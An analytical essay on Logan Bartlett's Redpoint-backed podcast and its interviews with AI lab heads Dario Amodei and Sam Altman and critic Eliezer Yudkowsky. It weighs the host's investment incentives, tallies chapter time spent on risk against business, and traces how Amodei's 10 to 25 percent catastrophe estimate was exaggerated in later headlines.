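# Logan Bartlett's interviews with AI lab leaders and how far to rely on them

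## The show, its host and his firm's investments in AI

*The Logan Bartlett Show* is an American interview podcast about technology companies and their investors. Redpoint Ventures, a California venture capital firm, publishes it, and Logan Bartlett, one of the firm's managing directors, hosts it. Venture capital firms invest other people's money in young companies in exchange for shares, and the companies they hold shares in are called their portfolio companies. Most of Bartlett's guests run software businesses, but in 2023 and 2024 he also interviewed the heads of two frontier AI labs (the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) and one of the labs' best-known critics.

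Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic who has argued for many years that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, appeared on Redpoint Ventures' *The Logan Bartlett Show* on 6 May 2023 and talked for three hours and 18 minutes. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, followed on 6 October 2023 for an hour and 49 minutes. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, appeared for 46 minutes in an episode dated 14 May 2024.

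Outsiders see little of how a lab makes decisions, so a long recorded conversation with its chief executive looks like good evidence. Its value depends partly on the host, who chooses what to ask, stress and put in the title. This framing affects how the audience understands the subject. A host who invests for a living has his own reasons to ask about some things and not others. Bartlett has discussed his reasons publicly several times, which makes them easier to establish.

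### From *Three Cartoon Avatars* to a playbook

Bartlett started the podcast in February 2022. He recalled on Newcomer's *VC Twitter Ghostwriters (w/Logan Bartlett)* (2022) that he had seen the success of *All-In*, on which four wealthy investors discuss the news, and wanted to make a foil to it for "the non billionaire class". He had two co-hosts at first, which presumably explains the original title, *Three Cartoon Avatars*. The Logan Bartlett Show's *An Interview with Keith Rabois on Why He Tweets*, the thirteenth episode, still carried that title. By the twentieth, the podcast was called *Cartoon Avatars*, one co-host had left to build an app, and Bartlett's regular partner was now the entrepreneur Zach Weinberg.

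The early programme was chatty. Bartlett's team billed The Logan Bartlett Show as a Saturday morning podcast about the tech news with his friends, and the Winamp blurb for *Cartoon Avatars* offered memes, "Twitter beefs" and "idiot billionaires". The show also included debates, such as Weinberg's with defenders of cryptocurrency. When the journalist David Lidsky profiled Bartlett in January 2023, Shapira (2023), an admirer quoted in the piece, recalled praising the show as the forum for debate that the industry had lacked. The profile, which Trusted Insight (2023) reposted in part, marked the change from *Cartoon Avatars* to the present name.

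With the new name the show became more of a business programme. On Apple Podcasts, Redpoint now describes *The Logan Bartlett Show* as "the ultimate playbook to make you a better CEO, investor or board member", with lessons on hiring, sales, product and fundraising. Episodes 101 to 150, which ran from April 2024 to September 2025, are a fair sample. Their guests came from Uber, Zoom, Klarna and Dropbox, but also from a non-alcoholic brewery and a company that hopes to bring back the woolly mammoth. Only three of the fifty episodes had a guest with a direct tie to a frontier AI lab: Altman; Joe Hudson, a leadership coach who works with OpenAI's research teams; and Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board but came mainly to talk about Sierra, the start-up he runs. Earlier guests included Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which supplied the labs with training data.

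The chief executive of an AI lab is an unusual guest on this show, whose format is designed for people who run or finance companies. A listener who wants business advice will be more interested in what Altman's decisions mean for a business than in an hour on how OpenAI would handle a dangerous model.

The show appears to have stopped. The last episode in the listings is Taylor's, from 12 September 2025. The podcast app Castbox listed 163 episodes of Redpoint Ventures' *The Logan Bartlett Show* in October 2025, and a different directory listed the same total and the same newest episode in June 2026. (The producers numbered Taylor's episode 150; the other thirteen may be unnumbered extras.) Redpoint had already slowed from nearly weekly episodes in the spring of 2025 to only two in the twelve weeks after 20 June. In December 2026 the firm's own page, Redpoint's *The Logan Bartlett Show*, still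 advertised new material "every Friday" above an empty episode list. The list may have failed to load, and the page carries no notice that the show has ended.

The size of the show's audience is harder to determine. Castbox counted 195 subscribers and 5,709 plays, but we can't estimate the total from those figures because Castbox is a small app and they leave out YouTube, Spotify and Apple, where most of the listening probably happened.

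### What a venture capital firm gets from a podcast

A founder with a promising company can often take money from any of several firms, so the firms compete to be chosen. In late 2021, before he had a podcast, Bartlett gave the journalist Eric Newcomer a slide presentation about this competition. He had already shown it to some of Redpoint's limited partners, the investors whose money the firm manages. In it, he described an industry in which picking good companies no longer guaranteed access to the next one. According to the summary in Newcomer's *A Twitter Troll's Take on the Future of Investing*, Bartlett argued that publishing and star power had become key factors in who won deals.

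A year later he explained it to Newcomer by comparing venture capital to television. In the early 2000s a few firms controlled the capital, and investors, like broadcast networks, had to avoid offending anyone. After 2008 the market became more like cable, with specialised funds and investors who blogged. By 2020 money was so plentiful that founders could choose an investor the way viewers choose something to stream. Bartlett thought investors now did better by appealing strongly to a few people. He applied this to himself: he was 34, came from finance, had never run a company, and wondered why anyone would choose him over a more successful investor. He said being a familiar name helped. "I've seen it be super advantageous for me," he said, though he admitted that he could not calculate the return.

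He was more specific in November 2023, seven weeks after the Amodei interview, on Turpentine VC (2023), a podcast for investors. Bartlett compared a venture capital firm to an email address. The firm's name after the @ sign, Redpoint, gets its investors a meeting with a founder, but the individual named before it wins the deal. He said Redpoint should expect to win at most half of the deals it pursues. By that reasoning, a podcast in an investor's own name builds the personal reputation that helps win deals.

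Bartlett's podcast was part of a wider trend in venture capital. A partner at Bain Capital Ventures told Fortune (2022) that people who had built audiences through podcasts and social media were "now sought-after as investors". Redpoint hired a TikTok creator to promote its brand, and it publishes another podcast, *Unsupervised Learning*, entirely about AI. In *Is Personal Brand the Next Wave of VC Strategy?*, one of Redpoint's own backers asked Bartlett whether content marketing was a critical tool for finding deals (Finkelstein, 2022). Seeking attention was a reversal for Redpoint, which by Bartlett's account had avoided the press for about fifteen years after raising enormous, highly publicized funds at the height of the internet bubble.

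Bartlett also has a personal motive. He told Turpentine VC that perhaps his biggest reason for continuing the show was the satisfaction of having something of his own to improve, after a career spent advising other people. But that satisfaction and the commercial benefit both depend on getting well-known guests.

Bartlett has not said that he goes easy on anyone, so the effect of his incentives on an interview with a lab's chief executive has to be inferred. He needs Altman or Amodei to agree to appear, and future guests can see how he treated earlier ones. The founders he hopes to invest in are also listening. He told Turpentine VC that he dislikes having strangers angry at him and tries to be diplomatic about what he does and does not know, which also suggests he would go easy on guests. He will probably get them to relax and talk, which is useful as evidence, but will less often press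 a question they have dodged. Apple Podcasts has too few listener reviews to show whether he does. One reviewer praised him in October 2023 for "pushing back on guests"; another, in June 2022, dismissed the show as a poor imitation of *All-In* that served mostly to promote the hosts' own investments.

### Bartlett's own investments

Before joining Redpoint, Bartlett spent four years in investment banking, at Deutsche Bank and Spurrier Capital Partners, and nearly six at the venture capital firm Battery Ventures, according to StepStone Group's *Logan Bartlett*. Redpoint turned him down for a job in 2013 but hired him at the end of 2019, when he was thinking of raising his own fund. Redpoint's *Logan Bartlett* describes his field as enterprise software (software for businesses), mostly at Series B and Series C, usually the second and third large funding rounds after a start-up's initial seed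 round. He led the firm's investments in Ramp (company cards and expenses), Cyera (data security), Monte Carlo, FloQast, Scribe and others.

None of these companies is a frontier AI lab, but the labs matter to all of them. A business software company that builds a lab's model into its product gains when models get better and cheaper. But the lab may start selling something similar, or customers may ask a general model to do the job instead. Ramp is an example of how such a company can gain. When its chief executive, Eric Glyman, returned to the show in July 2024, he and Bartlett discussed an AI assistant that Ramp's staff use inside the chat program Slack, and how a start-up can protect itself from competitors in AI.

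An investor with such holdings has good reason to ask Altman what OpenAI will build next and what it will charge. These are honest questions that his listeners share, and their answers are the ones most useful to his portfolio companies.

Bartlett also had reservations about AI as an investment. In the same November 2023 conversation on Turpentine VC, he complained that investors had learned nothing from the inflated prices of 2021, doubted that AI start-ups without revenue deserved valuations of half a billion dollars, and argued that in a new technology the losers are easier to predict than the winners. His colleagues sounded more bullish. Two senior Redpoint partners appeared on The Logan Bartlett Show in an episode whose title said AI would be bigger than mobile.

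### Redpoint's stakes in the labs' competitors

Redpoint is much larger than Bartlett's part of it. The firm manages $7.2 billion and has backed more than 578 companies since 1999, according to Kaji in *Navigating growth stage investing in today's AI driven market*. Two of those companies develop AI models and so compete with Bartlett's guests.

One is Poolside, a Paris company. Redpoint's *Poolside* dates the firm's first investment to the company's 2023 seed round and gives the company's aim as "AGI for software creation". AGI (artificial general intelligence) loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The other is Mistral, a French developer of openly released language models, founded in April 2023 by former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind. Employbl's *Mistral Funding & Investors* includes Redpoint among the seed investors. Employbl only collects data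 from elsewhere, but Startups Gallery's *Top Startups Backed by Redpoint Ventures* also lists Mistral.

Employbl dates Mistral's next, much larger funding round to October 2023, so Redpoint must have bought its Mistral shares in the six months or so before that. It very probably held them when Bartlett interviewed Amodei on 6 October. By the time he interviewed Altman the following May, Redpoint had invested in both companies.

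There is no sign that Redpoint has held shares in Anthropic or OpenAI. Neither lab is on Startups Gallery's list, but that list has only 22 names. Redpoint also does not include either lab among the successes it advertises. This is stronger evidence, because a firm that still mentions its old investment in Netflix would be unlikely to leave out one in OpenAI. A small or indirect holding remains possible.

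Assuming Redpoint had no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, Bartlett does not have the most obvious conflict of interest, which is profiting when a guest's company looks good. Redpoint does own shares in the labs' rivals and in their customers, and these give it conflicting interests. It gains from its stakes in rivals such as Mistral or Poolside if customers grow wary of OpenAI, but the companies it owns that depend on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models need those models to be good, cheap and dependable. A long pause in AI development, or a licensing system that only the largest labs could afford, would hurt both groups. If Redpoint's holdings bias the interviews at all, the bias is more likely to show in how Bartlett handles proposals to slow AI down than in any favour he shows to Altman or Amodei.

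Bartlett is also less closely tied to those two stakes than the firm's name suggests. He told Turpentine VC that Redpoint raises its early-stage and growth funds separately, and that the two teams make their own investment decisions. Bartlett works on the growth side. Seed investments like those in Mistral and Poolside would normally belong to the early-stage fund, so he may have had little or no money at stake in them. They were still his colleagues' investments, under the same brand. The need for guests and goodwill is probably a stronger influence on him, and it would exist even if Redpoint had no investments in AI companies.

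### What the show tells its listeners

Listeners can easily tell that a venture capital firm is behind the show. The standard notes under each episode introduce Bartlett as an investor at Redpoint and name four of its investments: Snowflake, DraftKings, Twilio and Netflix. The notes for the Altman episode list the same four. They don't mention that Redpoint had backed Mistral and Poolside, two of OpenAI's competitors, which would have been more relevant.

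Disclosure is uneven even for guests from Redpoint's portfolio companies. At least six of the fifty episodes from 101 to 150 featured guests from companies Redpoint had backed: two from Snowflake and one each from Ramp, Cyera, HashiCorp and Stripe. The standard notes cover Snowflake, and the summary of the Ramp episode calls Glyman a "portfolio founder". The summaries for Cyera, HashiCorp and Stripe mention no investment, although Bartlett himself led the investment in Cyera. He may have mentioned these holdings aloud in the recordings with those guests or with Altman, but it is impossible to tell from the written notes.

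## How much of the interviews concerns business and how much concerns risk

Bartlett's incentives suggest that he would rather ask a lab's chief executive about business than about danger. The show's notes allow a rough check, because they list the topic and start time of each chapter in an interview. Each chapter lasts until the next one starts, and the last ends with the interview. In the Amodei interview, for example, the chapter on pausing AI runs from 34:26 to 36:27, which is two minutes and one second.

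A chapter counts here as being about risk if it covers catastrophe, misuse, loss of control, pausing AI or a lab's safety policy. It counts as commercial if it covers funding, revenue, products, customers or advice for companies building on AI. Many chapters are neither, such as those about a guest's career.

### Amodei: 27% risk, 9% business

The chapter titles below come from the directory entry for *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), which still uses the show's old name, Cartoon Avatars.

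| Chapter | Length | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Intro | 1:20 | neither |
| Joining OpenAI | 13:11 | neither |
| Are scaling and AI safety intertwined? | 6:00 | risk |
| Anthropic Early Days | 3:33 | neither |
| Amazon's Investment in Anthropic | 0:15 | commercial |
| FTX investment in Anthropic | 1:31 | commercial |
| Anthropic's Business Today | 5:01 | commercial |
| Dario's Advice For Builders | 3:35 | commercial |
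| Should we pause AI progress? | 2:01 | risk |
| Future of AI | 1:28 | neither |
| Dario's Biggest AI Safety Concerns | 7:02 | risk |
| How Anthropic Deals With AI Bias | 4:32 | borderline |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 7:07 | risk |
| Testifying in front of Congress | 2:49 | borderline |
| Will AI destroy humanity? | 0:35 | risk |
| GPT3 vs GPT4 | 2:26 | neither |
| The memification of a CEO | 7:04 | neither |
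| What are you most surprised by with AI? | 7:33 | neither |
| Why don't you like the term AGI? | 4:47 | neither |
| 2024 AI Predictions | 11:55 | neither |
| Dario's opinion on open-source models | 4:18 | neither |
| Probability of AI Catastrophe | 2:49 | risk |
| Misuse of AI | 3:52 | risk |
| Looking ahead: Dario's optimistic outlook on AI | 4:34 | neither |

The seven risk chapters take up 29 minutes and 26 seconds, or 27%, of the interview's 109 minutes and 18 seconds. The four commercial chapters take up 10 minutes and 22 seconds, or 9%. More than half of the interview concerns neither risk nor business.

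The two borderline chapters could reasonably count as risk. Bias is a harm that a lab's safety staff work on, and Amodei's testimony to a Senate subcommittee that July was largely about AI helping people make biological weapons. With both included, the risk share rises to 36:47, or 34%. It would be 38% if the chapter on open-source models were also counted as mainly about misuse, and 21% if the chapter on scaling and safety were left out as mostly company history. Counting the open-source chapter as commercial instead would bring the commercial share to only 13%. The exact percentage depends on how the chapters are sorted, but on any of these counts Bartlett spent more time on risk than on business.

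Bartlett's incentives would not predict this much attention to risk. The guest may be part of the reason, since Anthropic presents itself as a lab founded for the sake of safety and an interviewer could hardly avoid the subject. But another investor discussed risk much less with the same guest. *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), a conversation that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz posted eleven days earlier, has no chapter on catastrophe. Bartlett may also have become interested in the subject himself, as he had spent more than three hours with Yudkowsky five months before.

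The shortest chapters are more surprising. Those whose headings deal with who paid for the lab last less than two minutes in total. The chapter on Amazon lasts 15 seconds, and the one on FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had put money into Anthropic before going bankrupt, lasts a minute and a half. As an investor, Bartlett is well placed to ask what a large shareholder gets for its money, and the subject was in the news. Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), published ten days before the episode, described Anthropic as having just received billions from Amazon and Google. Bartlett may have recorded the conversation before Amazon announced its deal, which could explain why that chapter is so short.

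Bartlett spent about two minutes on pausing AI, the subject on which Redpoint's holdings were most likely to affect his questions. He deserves credit for raising it, but two minutes is very little time for a proposal with so many practical difficulties.

These short chapters cannot be timed precisely. Redpoint also ran the interview on its AI podcast, Unsupervised Learning, as *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on the Future of AGI*. In that episode's chapter list, nearly every chapter starts exactly 40 seconds earlier, presumably because the introduction is shorter. The chapter on pausing starts 72 seconds earlier, so somebody moved its start by about half a minute, making it longer and the advice for builders shorter. The shift hardly changes the totals, but it is twice the length of the Amazon chapter.

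### Altman: a launch-day interview

Bartlett spoke to Altman on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text. The list in Cartoon Avatars' *Sam Altman (CEO, OpenAI) talks GPT-4o and Predicts the Future of AI* (2024) has four chapters that touch on risk:

- interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model (0:53)
- ethics and regulation (2:15)
- "the safety paradigm" (1:29)
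- fast takeoff, a scenario in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a very short time (1:48)

Together they take 6:25 of 46:30, or 14%. The single chapter on OpenAI's business takes almost exactly as long, at 6:21.

The two subjects look evenly matched here partly because this count defines risk broadly. It includes ethics and regulation, which resemble the two borderline chapters in the Amodei interview. Without ethics and regulation, risk takes up 4:10 of Altman's interview, or 9%, compared with 27% of Amodei's on the same strict count. The business share is probably too low, because questions about products count as business and three more chapters, 6:52 in all, deal with the new model. One of them, on how OpenAI built it, may be more technical than commercial. If all three count, business takes up 28% of the interview.

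The GPT-4o launch is the most obvious explanation. A chief executive who agrees to an interview on launch day expects to talk about the product, and this interview was less than half as long as Amodei's. Still, the longest chapter, "Navigating Personal and Professional Challenges", has no obvious connection to GPT-4o. At 9:22, it is longer than the four risk chapters combined.

That title also shows how a chapter list can hide what was discussed. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman six months earlier and taken him back within days. If he and Bartlett discussed this under "challenges", the risk count omits several minutes on who can overrule the head of a frontier AI lab. The Amodei titles are often questions, so their subjects are fairly clear, but "Navigating AI Ethics and Regulation" could cover nearly anything.

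### Yudkowsky: three hours on risk and four minutes on investors

Nearly the whole conversation with Yudkowsky is about why he expects AI to kill everyone. According to The Logan Bartlett Show's *Eliezer Yudkowsky (AI Safety Expert) Explains How AI Could Destroy Humanity*, Bartlett wanted to understand how Yudkowsky reached his view and to help "bridge the divide" between people who expect disaster and people who see no great problem.

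Chapter titles are a poor guide to how much of the Yudkowsky interview concerns risk. Only seven chapters have titles that plainly concern danger or survival, among them "The deadly stuff", which lasts almost 22 minutes. Together they come to 82 minutes, or 41%. But the chapter called "Protein folding" is probably about risk too, because Yudkowsky often uses the subject to explain how an AI without a body could get dangerous things built in the physical world. "Loss function" refers to the score that training pushes a model to improve, and he has long argued that a model trained this way may end up wanting something else. He has one subject, but the steps of his argument have technical names, so someone who sorted the chapters by title without knowing his work would miss half of the argument.

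He also spent time on the labs themselves. Two consecutive chapters, one on Elon Musk and OpenAI and one on an interview with Altman, last 22 and a half minutes in total.

The last chapter of the Yudkowsky interview, "What role do VCs play in this?", is about venture capitalists. It starts at 3:14:08 and, going by the running time of 3:17:57 in the Cartoon Avatars entry, lasts just under four minutes, or 2% of the episode. Neither of the chief executives' interviews has a chapter on the subject. Bartlett, a venture capitalist himself, deserves some credit for asking Yudkowsky, who thinks the industry is heading for catastrophe, about venture capital's part in it. But he left the question until the very end, when there was little time to pursue the answer. The show has not published a transcript, and the one that the podcast app Metacast advertises is available only in the app. Without a reliable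 written account of Yudkowsky's answer, anyone who wants to cite his view of investors has to listen to the chapter.

### What a question about business can reveal

The counts measure how long a subject was discussed, but an answer doesn't always stay on the subject of the question. Fortune reported that when an interviewer at one of its conferences in July 2023 asked Amodei about starting Anthropic, he turned to safety, saying he had left OpenAI because he wanted to build a model people could trust more.

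Amodei gave a more useful answer at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, when asked about products and strategy. He recalled that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude, its AI model, for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, because the company was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences". He was still speaking well of his own company, and outsiders can't confirm the motive. But he described a decision made at a particular time, with commercial consequences, so a listener learns more from it than from a general statement that Anthropic takes safety seriously. Questions about investors and customers can similarly reveal who could press a lab to release a model early, or whether its customers will pay for extra testing.

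Answers about risk can be weak evidence because a well-prepared guest can restate company policy. The longest risk chapter in the Amodei interview, at just over seven minutes, is about Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which commits the company to stronger safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic had published the policy less than three weeks before the episode came out, so the chapter is useful evidence only where Bartlett got Amodei to go beyond the text, for instance by asking who decides that a model is too dangerous to release and what happens if a competitor releases one first.

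The chapter list doesn't show whether Bartlett questioned his guests closely. The notes for the three interviews come without transcripts, and a seven-minute chapter could be one uninterrupted answer or a dozen sharp exchanges. Very short chapters are easier to interpret, because they leave no time for a second or third question. "Will AI destroy humanity?" takes 35 seconds of the Amodei interview. Bartlett returned to the subject near the end, when Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 percent, but that chapter is also under three minutes long. Altman's four risk chapters average 96 seconds, which seems too short to question him closely on fast takeoff.

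### One interview, several titles

Many more people see an episode's title than listen to it, and Redpoint gave the Amodei interview at least two titles. On Bartlett's own show, the title included "AI Predictions Through 2030". On Unsupervised Learning, whose audience Redpoint addresses as "AI enthusiasts", it ended with "AI Doom Chances". AIPressRoom reposted the interview under a third title, *Anthropic CEO on Leaving OpenAI and Predictions for Future of AI*, but it is unclear whether Redpoint wrote that one.

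Each title matches some part of the conversation. The predictions for 2024 take twelve minutes and Amodei's time at OpenAI takes thirteen. The title with "doom chances" gives the most prominence to the shortest part, the chapter of less than three minutes. It also advertises his views on "the Future of AGI", although Bartlett spent nearly five minutes asking him why he dislikes the term "AGI".

The episode descriptions are misleading in a different way. Amodei's mentions his predictions, his departure from OpenAI and the developments that excite him, but not risk, which took up more than a quarter of the interview. Altman's does mention "the biggest opportunities and risks", although risk got far less time in his interview. Someone using the descriptions to choose the better episode on safety would probably pick the wrong one. Altman's episode had the same title on both podcasts, but Unsupervised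 Learning's *Sam Altman (CEO, OpenAI) Talks GPT-4o and Predicts the Future of AI* adds a closing discussion between two Redpoint partners, so listeners there also heard two investors interpret the interview.

The producers changed the title of the Yudkowsky interview after release. The original title remains on Bartlett's *Eliezer Yudkowsky (AI Safety Expert) Says It's Too Late to Save Humanity* (2023) and in the web address of the show's page, but the title displayed on that page now presents him as explaining how AI "could" destroy humanity. The producers have given no reason. The new title is calmer and may attract people whom the old one put off, but it presents his prediction as only a possibility. The description below it still refers to his conclusion that AI will "inevitably lead to our demise", which is much closer to the original title.

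## What the guests stood to gain, and how one answer spread

Both chief executives had something to promote when they spoke to Bartlett. Anthropic was raising money when Amodei's episode came out on 6 October 2023. Amazon had announced an investment of up to $4 billion less than two weeks earlier, and Google had agreed to put in $2 billion by the end of October, as Blaze Media's *Google invests $2 billion in AI company* reported. A deal that large takes time to negotiate, so Amodei was probably already in talks with Google.

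Amodei also had a policy to defend. On 1 November, he presented Anthropic's new responsible scaling policy at the British government's summit of politicians and heads of AI companies, according to the company's *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The campaign group Control AI was trying to stop the summit from endorsing such policies, which it thought would let labs make their models ever more powerful without real limits, according to its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*. Seven minutes on the policy in a friendly interview gave Amodei useful publicity.

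Altman had a more immediate interest, since he gave his interview on 13 May 2024, the day GPT-4o launched, and used some of it to recommend the model. According to *I watched Sam Altman's first interview post GPT4o launch*, from the newsletter RoboNuggets, he said he kept his phone beside him while he worked and asked it questions so he didn't have to stop and open a new window.

The fullest written account of Altman's views on safety is Podnews Insider's *Sam Altman talks GPT-4o and Predicts the Future of AI*, a weak source whose publisher warns that its summaries may be inaccurate. In it, Altman argues that releasing each model to the public and improving it step by step is safer than developing it in secret, because users reveal problems early. RoboNuggets reports a similar remark, that OpenAI might introduce GPT-5 through continuous improvements instead of one big launch, so the gist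 is probably right. Podnews Insider's summary leaves out regulation, so quoting Altman on it requires listening to the two-minute chapter that starts at 25:11.

Gradual release has merit because millions of users will find faults that a few hundred testers miss, but the argument also suits a company that launched a product the same day. Amodei has drawn the opposite lesson, saying that Anthropic acted responsibly by holding back its first model, and each man described his own company's practice as the careful one.

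That same week, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they had led the long-term safety team, which was working out how to control AI far more capable than people. On 17 May, three days after the episode came out, Leike wrote on X that safety culture and processes at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Leike soon joined Anthropic, so he was not neutral for long, but he had seen how OpenAI divided its resources. Bartlett could not have asked about the resignations because nobody had announced them yet, so his listeners heard a minute and a half on "the safety paradigm" without learning that the people responsible for much of it were unhappy enough to leave.

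### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics say that the heads of AI companies warn people about AI because the warnings help to sell it. A model that could endanger civilization must be powerful, and a company that worries about this in public looks like a responsible supplier.

*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) made a version of this argument about a long warning Amodei had just published. Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, called the essay a "novella-length marketing message" as well as a call to action. He noted how often Amodei mentioned Claude's "constitution", the written principles that distinguish Anthropic's model from its competitors. He also reported that the focus on safety had helped Anthropic win large corporate customers, because work meant to prevent catastrophes also makes a model more reliable. Amodei had already told Fortune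 in July 2023 that many of the company's early clients cared that a model not do anything unpredictable. Anthropic also handled the essay much like a product launch. The news site Axios disclosed in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that someone had given it the essay before publication.

Kahn did not think Amodei was being insincere. His point was that what Amodei believes the world needs is also what Anthropic sells.

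Nvidia, which makes the chips that labs train their models on, went further and accused Amodei of lobbying for "regulatory capture" (Fortune, 2025), meaning rules that a company shapes to its own advantage. Anthropic answered that he had called for a national transparency standard that would apply to Anthropic too. Nvidia had its own reasons to object, since Anthropic also supports export controls, which limit where Nvidia can sell its chips.

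The case against the marketing theory is that warnings can harm a company. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the frontier AI labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks away from a share listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

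The warnings are unlikely to have been deliberate marketing, since a company about to sell shares would hardly want a senior employee to announce that it has no plan for controlling its future products. The warnings reached lawmakers. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for other senators on the dangers of AI.

But Amodei took much less of a risk in October 2023. People tend to believe a statement more when it hurts the speaker, yet his estimate on Bartlett's show did not stop Google from investing in Anthropic a few weeks later. In August 2026 he was in a public dispute with critics such as the investor David Sacks, who said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue American driving licences. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) noted that Amodei made a rare post on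 X to defend how Anthropic talks about risk. Fortune (2026) quoted him as writing that honesty about the risks was right in itself and, for public trust, "no worse than, and may in fact be better than" ignoring them. If he is right, his warnings involve little sacrifice and are weaker evidence of his sincerity than they first seem.

Some critics think Anthropic sounds too calm. One complained, in a discussion on Sodium's page on the forum LessWrong, that the company talks about AI risk the way people talk about climate change, as a serious issue that nobody there is really worried about.

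Before he appeared on Bartlett's podcast, Amodei had given nearly the same estimate to a room of business executives. At a Fortune conference in July 2023, Kahn asked him whether he was an optimist or a pessimist. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that Amodei guessed things would go really well but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%", that they would go wrong. The similar answers make it unlikely that he adjusted the number to suit Bartlett or his audience, but they don't prove that he meant it, since a rehearsed line would also be consistent. The evidence best fits Kahn's reading that Amodei seems to believe what he says about the danger and that his company benefits from his saying it.

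### What the 10 to 25 percent covered

Amodei's estimate was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest quotation, in which his answer begins "I've often said". The figure combines the risks that the model itself could fail, that people, organizations or states could misuse it, and that it could set them against each other. He did not say that everyone would die, and none of the published quotations includes a date by which the catastrophe would happen.

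People usually call such a number a P(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. Some count only literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) takes the term to typically mean human extinction within this century. Estimates also differ in whether they assume that somebody builds extremely capable AI. Two people who both answer "20 percent" may therefore hold very different views.

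Amodei also paired his 10 to 25 percent estimate with a 75 to 90 percent chance that the technology arrives and "everything goes fine". The two ranges are exact complements, which leaves no room for any outcome in between. Yet in January 2026 he predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which is neither the end of civilization nor everything going fine. His numbers make more sense as a rough way of saying that things will probably go well but could go terribly wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer whose own estimate is 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", Axios reported.

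### From a range to "one in four"

Eric Newcomer, the journalist Bartlett had once given his slides to, quoted the estimate accurately on 17 October 2023. He gave the full range and added that even Amodei thought a more boring outcome was more likely. But the title he published it under, *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)*, was far more alarming than the quotation.

The wording changed the following week. On 25 October the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters published *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023), whose headline gave AI a "One-in-Four Chance of Destroying Humans". The article opened with Amodei warning of a one-in-four chance of "wiping out humanity". Blaze Media, another conservative outlet, used "one in four" in its headline about Google's investment. It cited a Daily Mail story that, by Blaze's account, kept Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent but changed the outcome to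 AI "destroying humanity".

These headlines made his estimate sound worse in two ways. One in four is the top of his range, which starts at one in ten. And a civilization-scale catastrophe could leave most people alive. Both NewsBusters and Blaze Media quoted him further down, including the 75 to 90 percent chance that all goes well, so a reader who finished either article could have corrected its headline.

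IBTimes UK also chose the highest number and turned the catastrophe into AI "destroying the world", but it was more careful in reporting that his figure included misuse by people and states. It dated his remark to "last week" and Blaze Media to "earlier this week", although the interview was about three weeks old by then.

An old answer probably became news because the British summit was approaching. Control AI formed that October to influence the summit, and it takes credit for putting AI on the front pages in Britain. IBTimes UK quoted the group's complaint that firms which thought their products might kill everyone were "calling the shots" on regulation. Control AI may well have pointed journalists to the interview, though there is no direct evidence that it did. The group went further than any headline, claiming on its campaign page that all the major AI labs admitted a 10 to 25 percent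 chance of AGI "wiping out humanity". The page cites no source, but the range matches Amodei's exactly and is probably his. If so, Control AI attributed one man's estimate to all the major labs and presented it as the chance of extinction, when it covered several kinds of catastrophe.

Amadori and colleagues, who quote the answer most fully, include Andrea Miotti, the founder of Control AI. Miotti's circle thus produced both the most careful and the loosest versions of the answer.

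### The same answer in 2025 and 2026

Amodei later simplified the estimate himself. When an interviewer asked for his P(doom) at an Axios event in September 2025, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". Axios' *There's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly* added that he was already on record with 25 percent, but on Bartlett's show that had been only his upper limit. He has not explained the change. He may have grown more worried in two years, or picked one number because it was easier to say on stage.

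Journalists then interpreted "really, really badly" for themselves. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* called it a "society-ending disaster". The headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* was milder and attached the figure to job losses and security risks. That badly understates the CEO's view, because he has predicted large job losses outright.

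Both versions of the number were still circulating in September 2026. During the alarm over Coxon's resignation, one Axios article gave Amodei's estimate as 25 percent, while another that week gave it as 10 to 25 percent. A widely consulted online table of P(doom) estimates also lists him at 10 to 25 percent, dated 17 September 2025, but cites an Axios report from that day that gives only 25 percent. The table's range probably comes from Bartlett's 2023 interview, with the newer article attached as a reference, though this is an inference.

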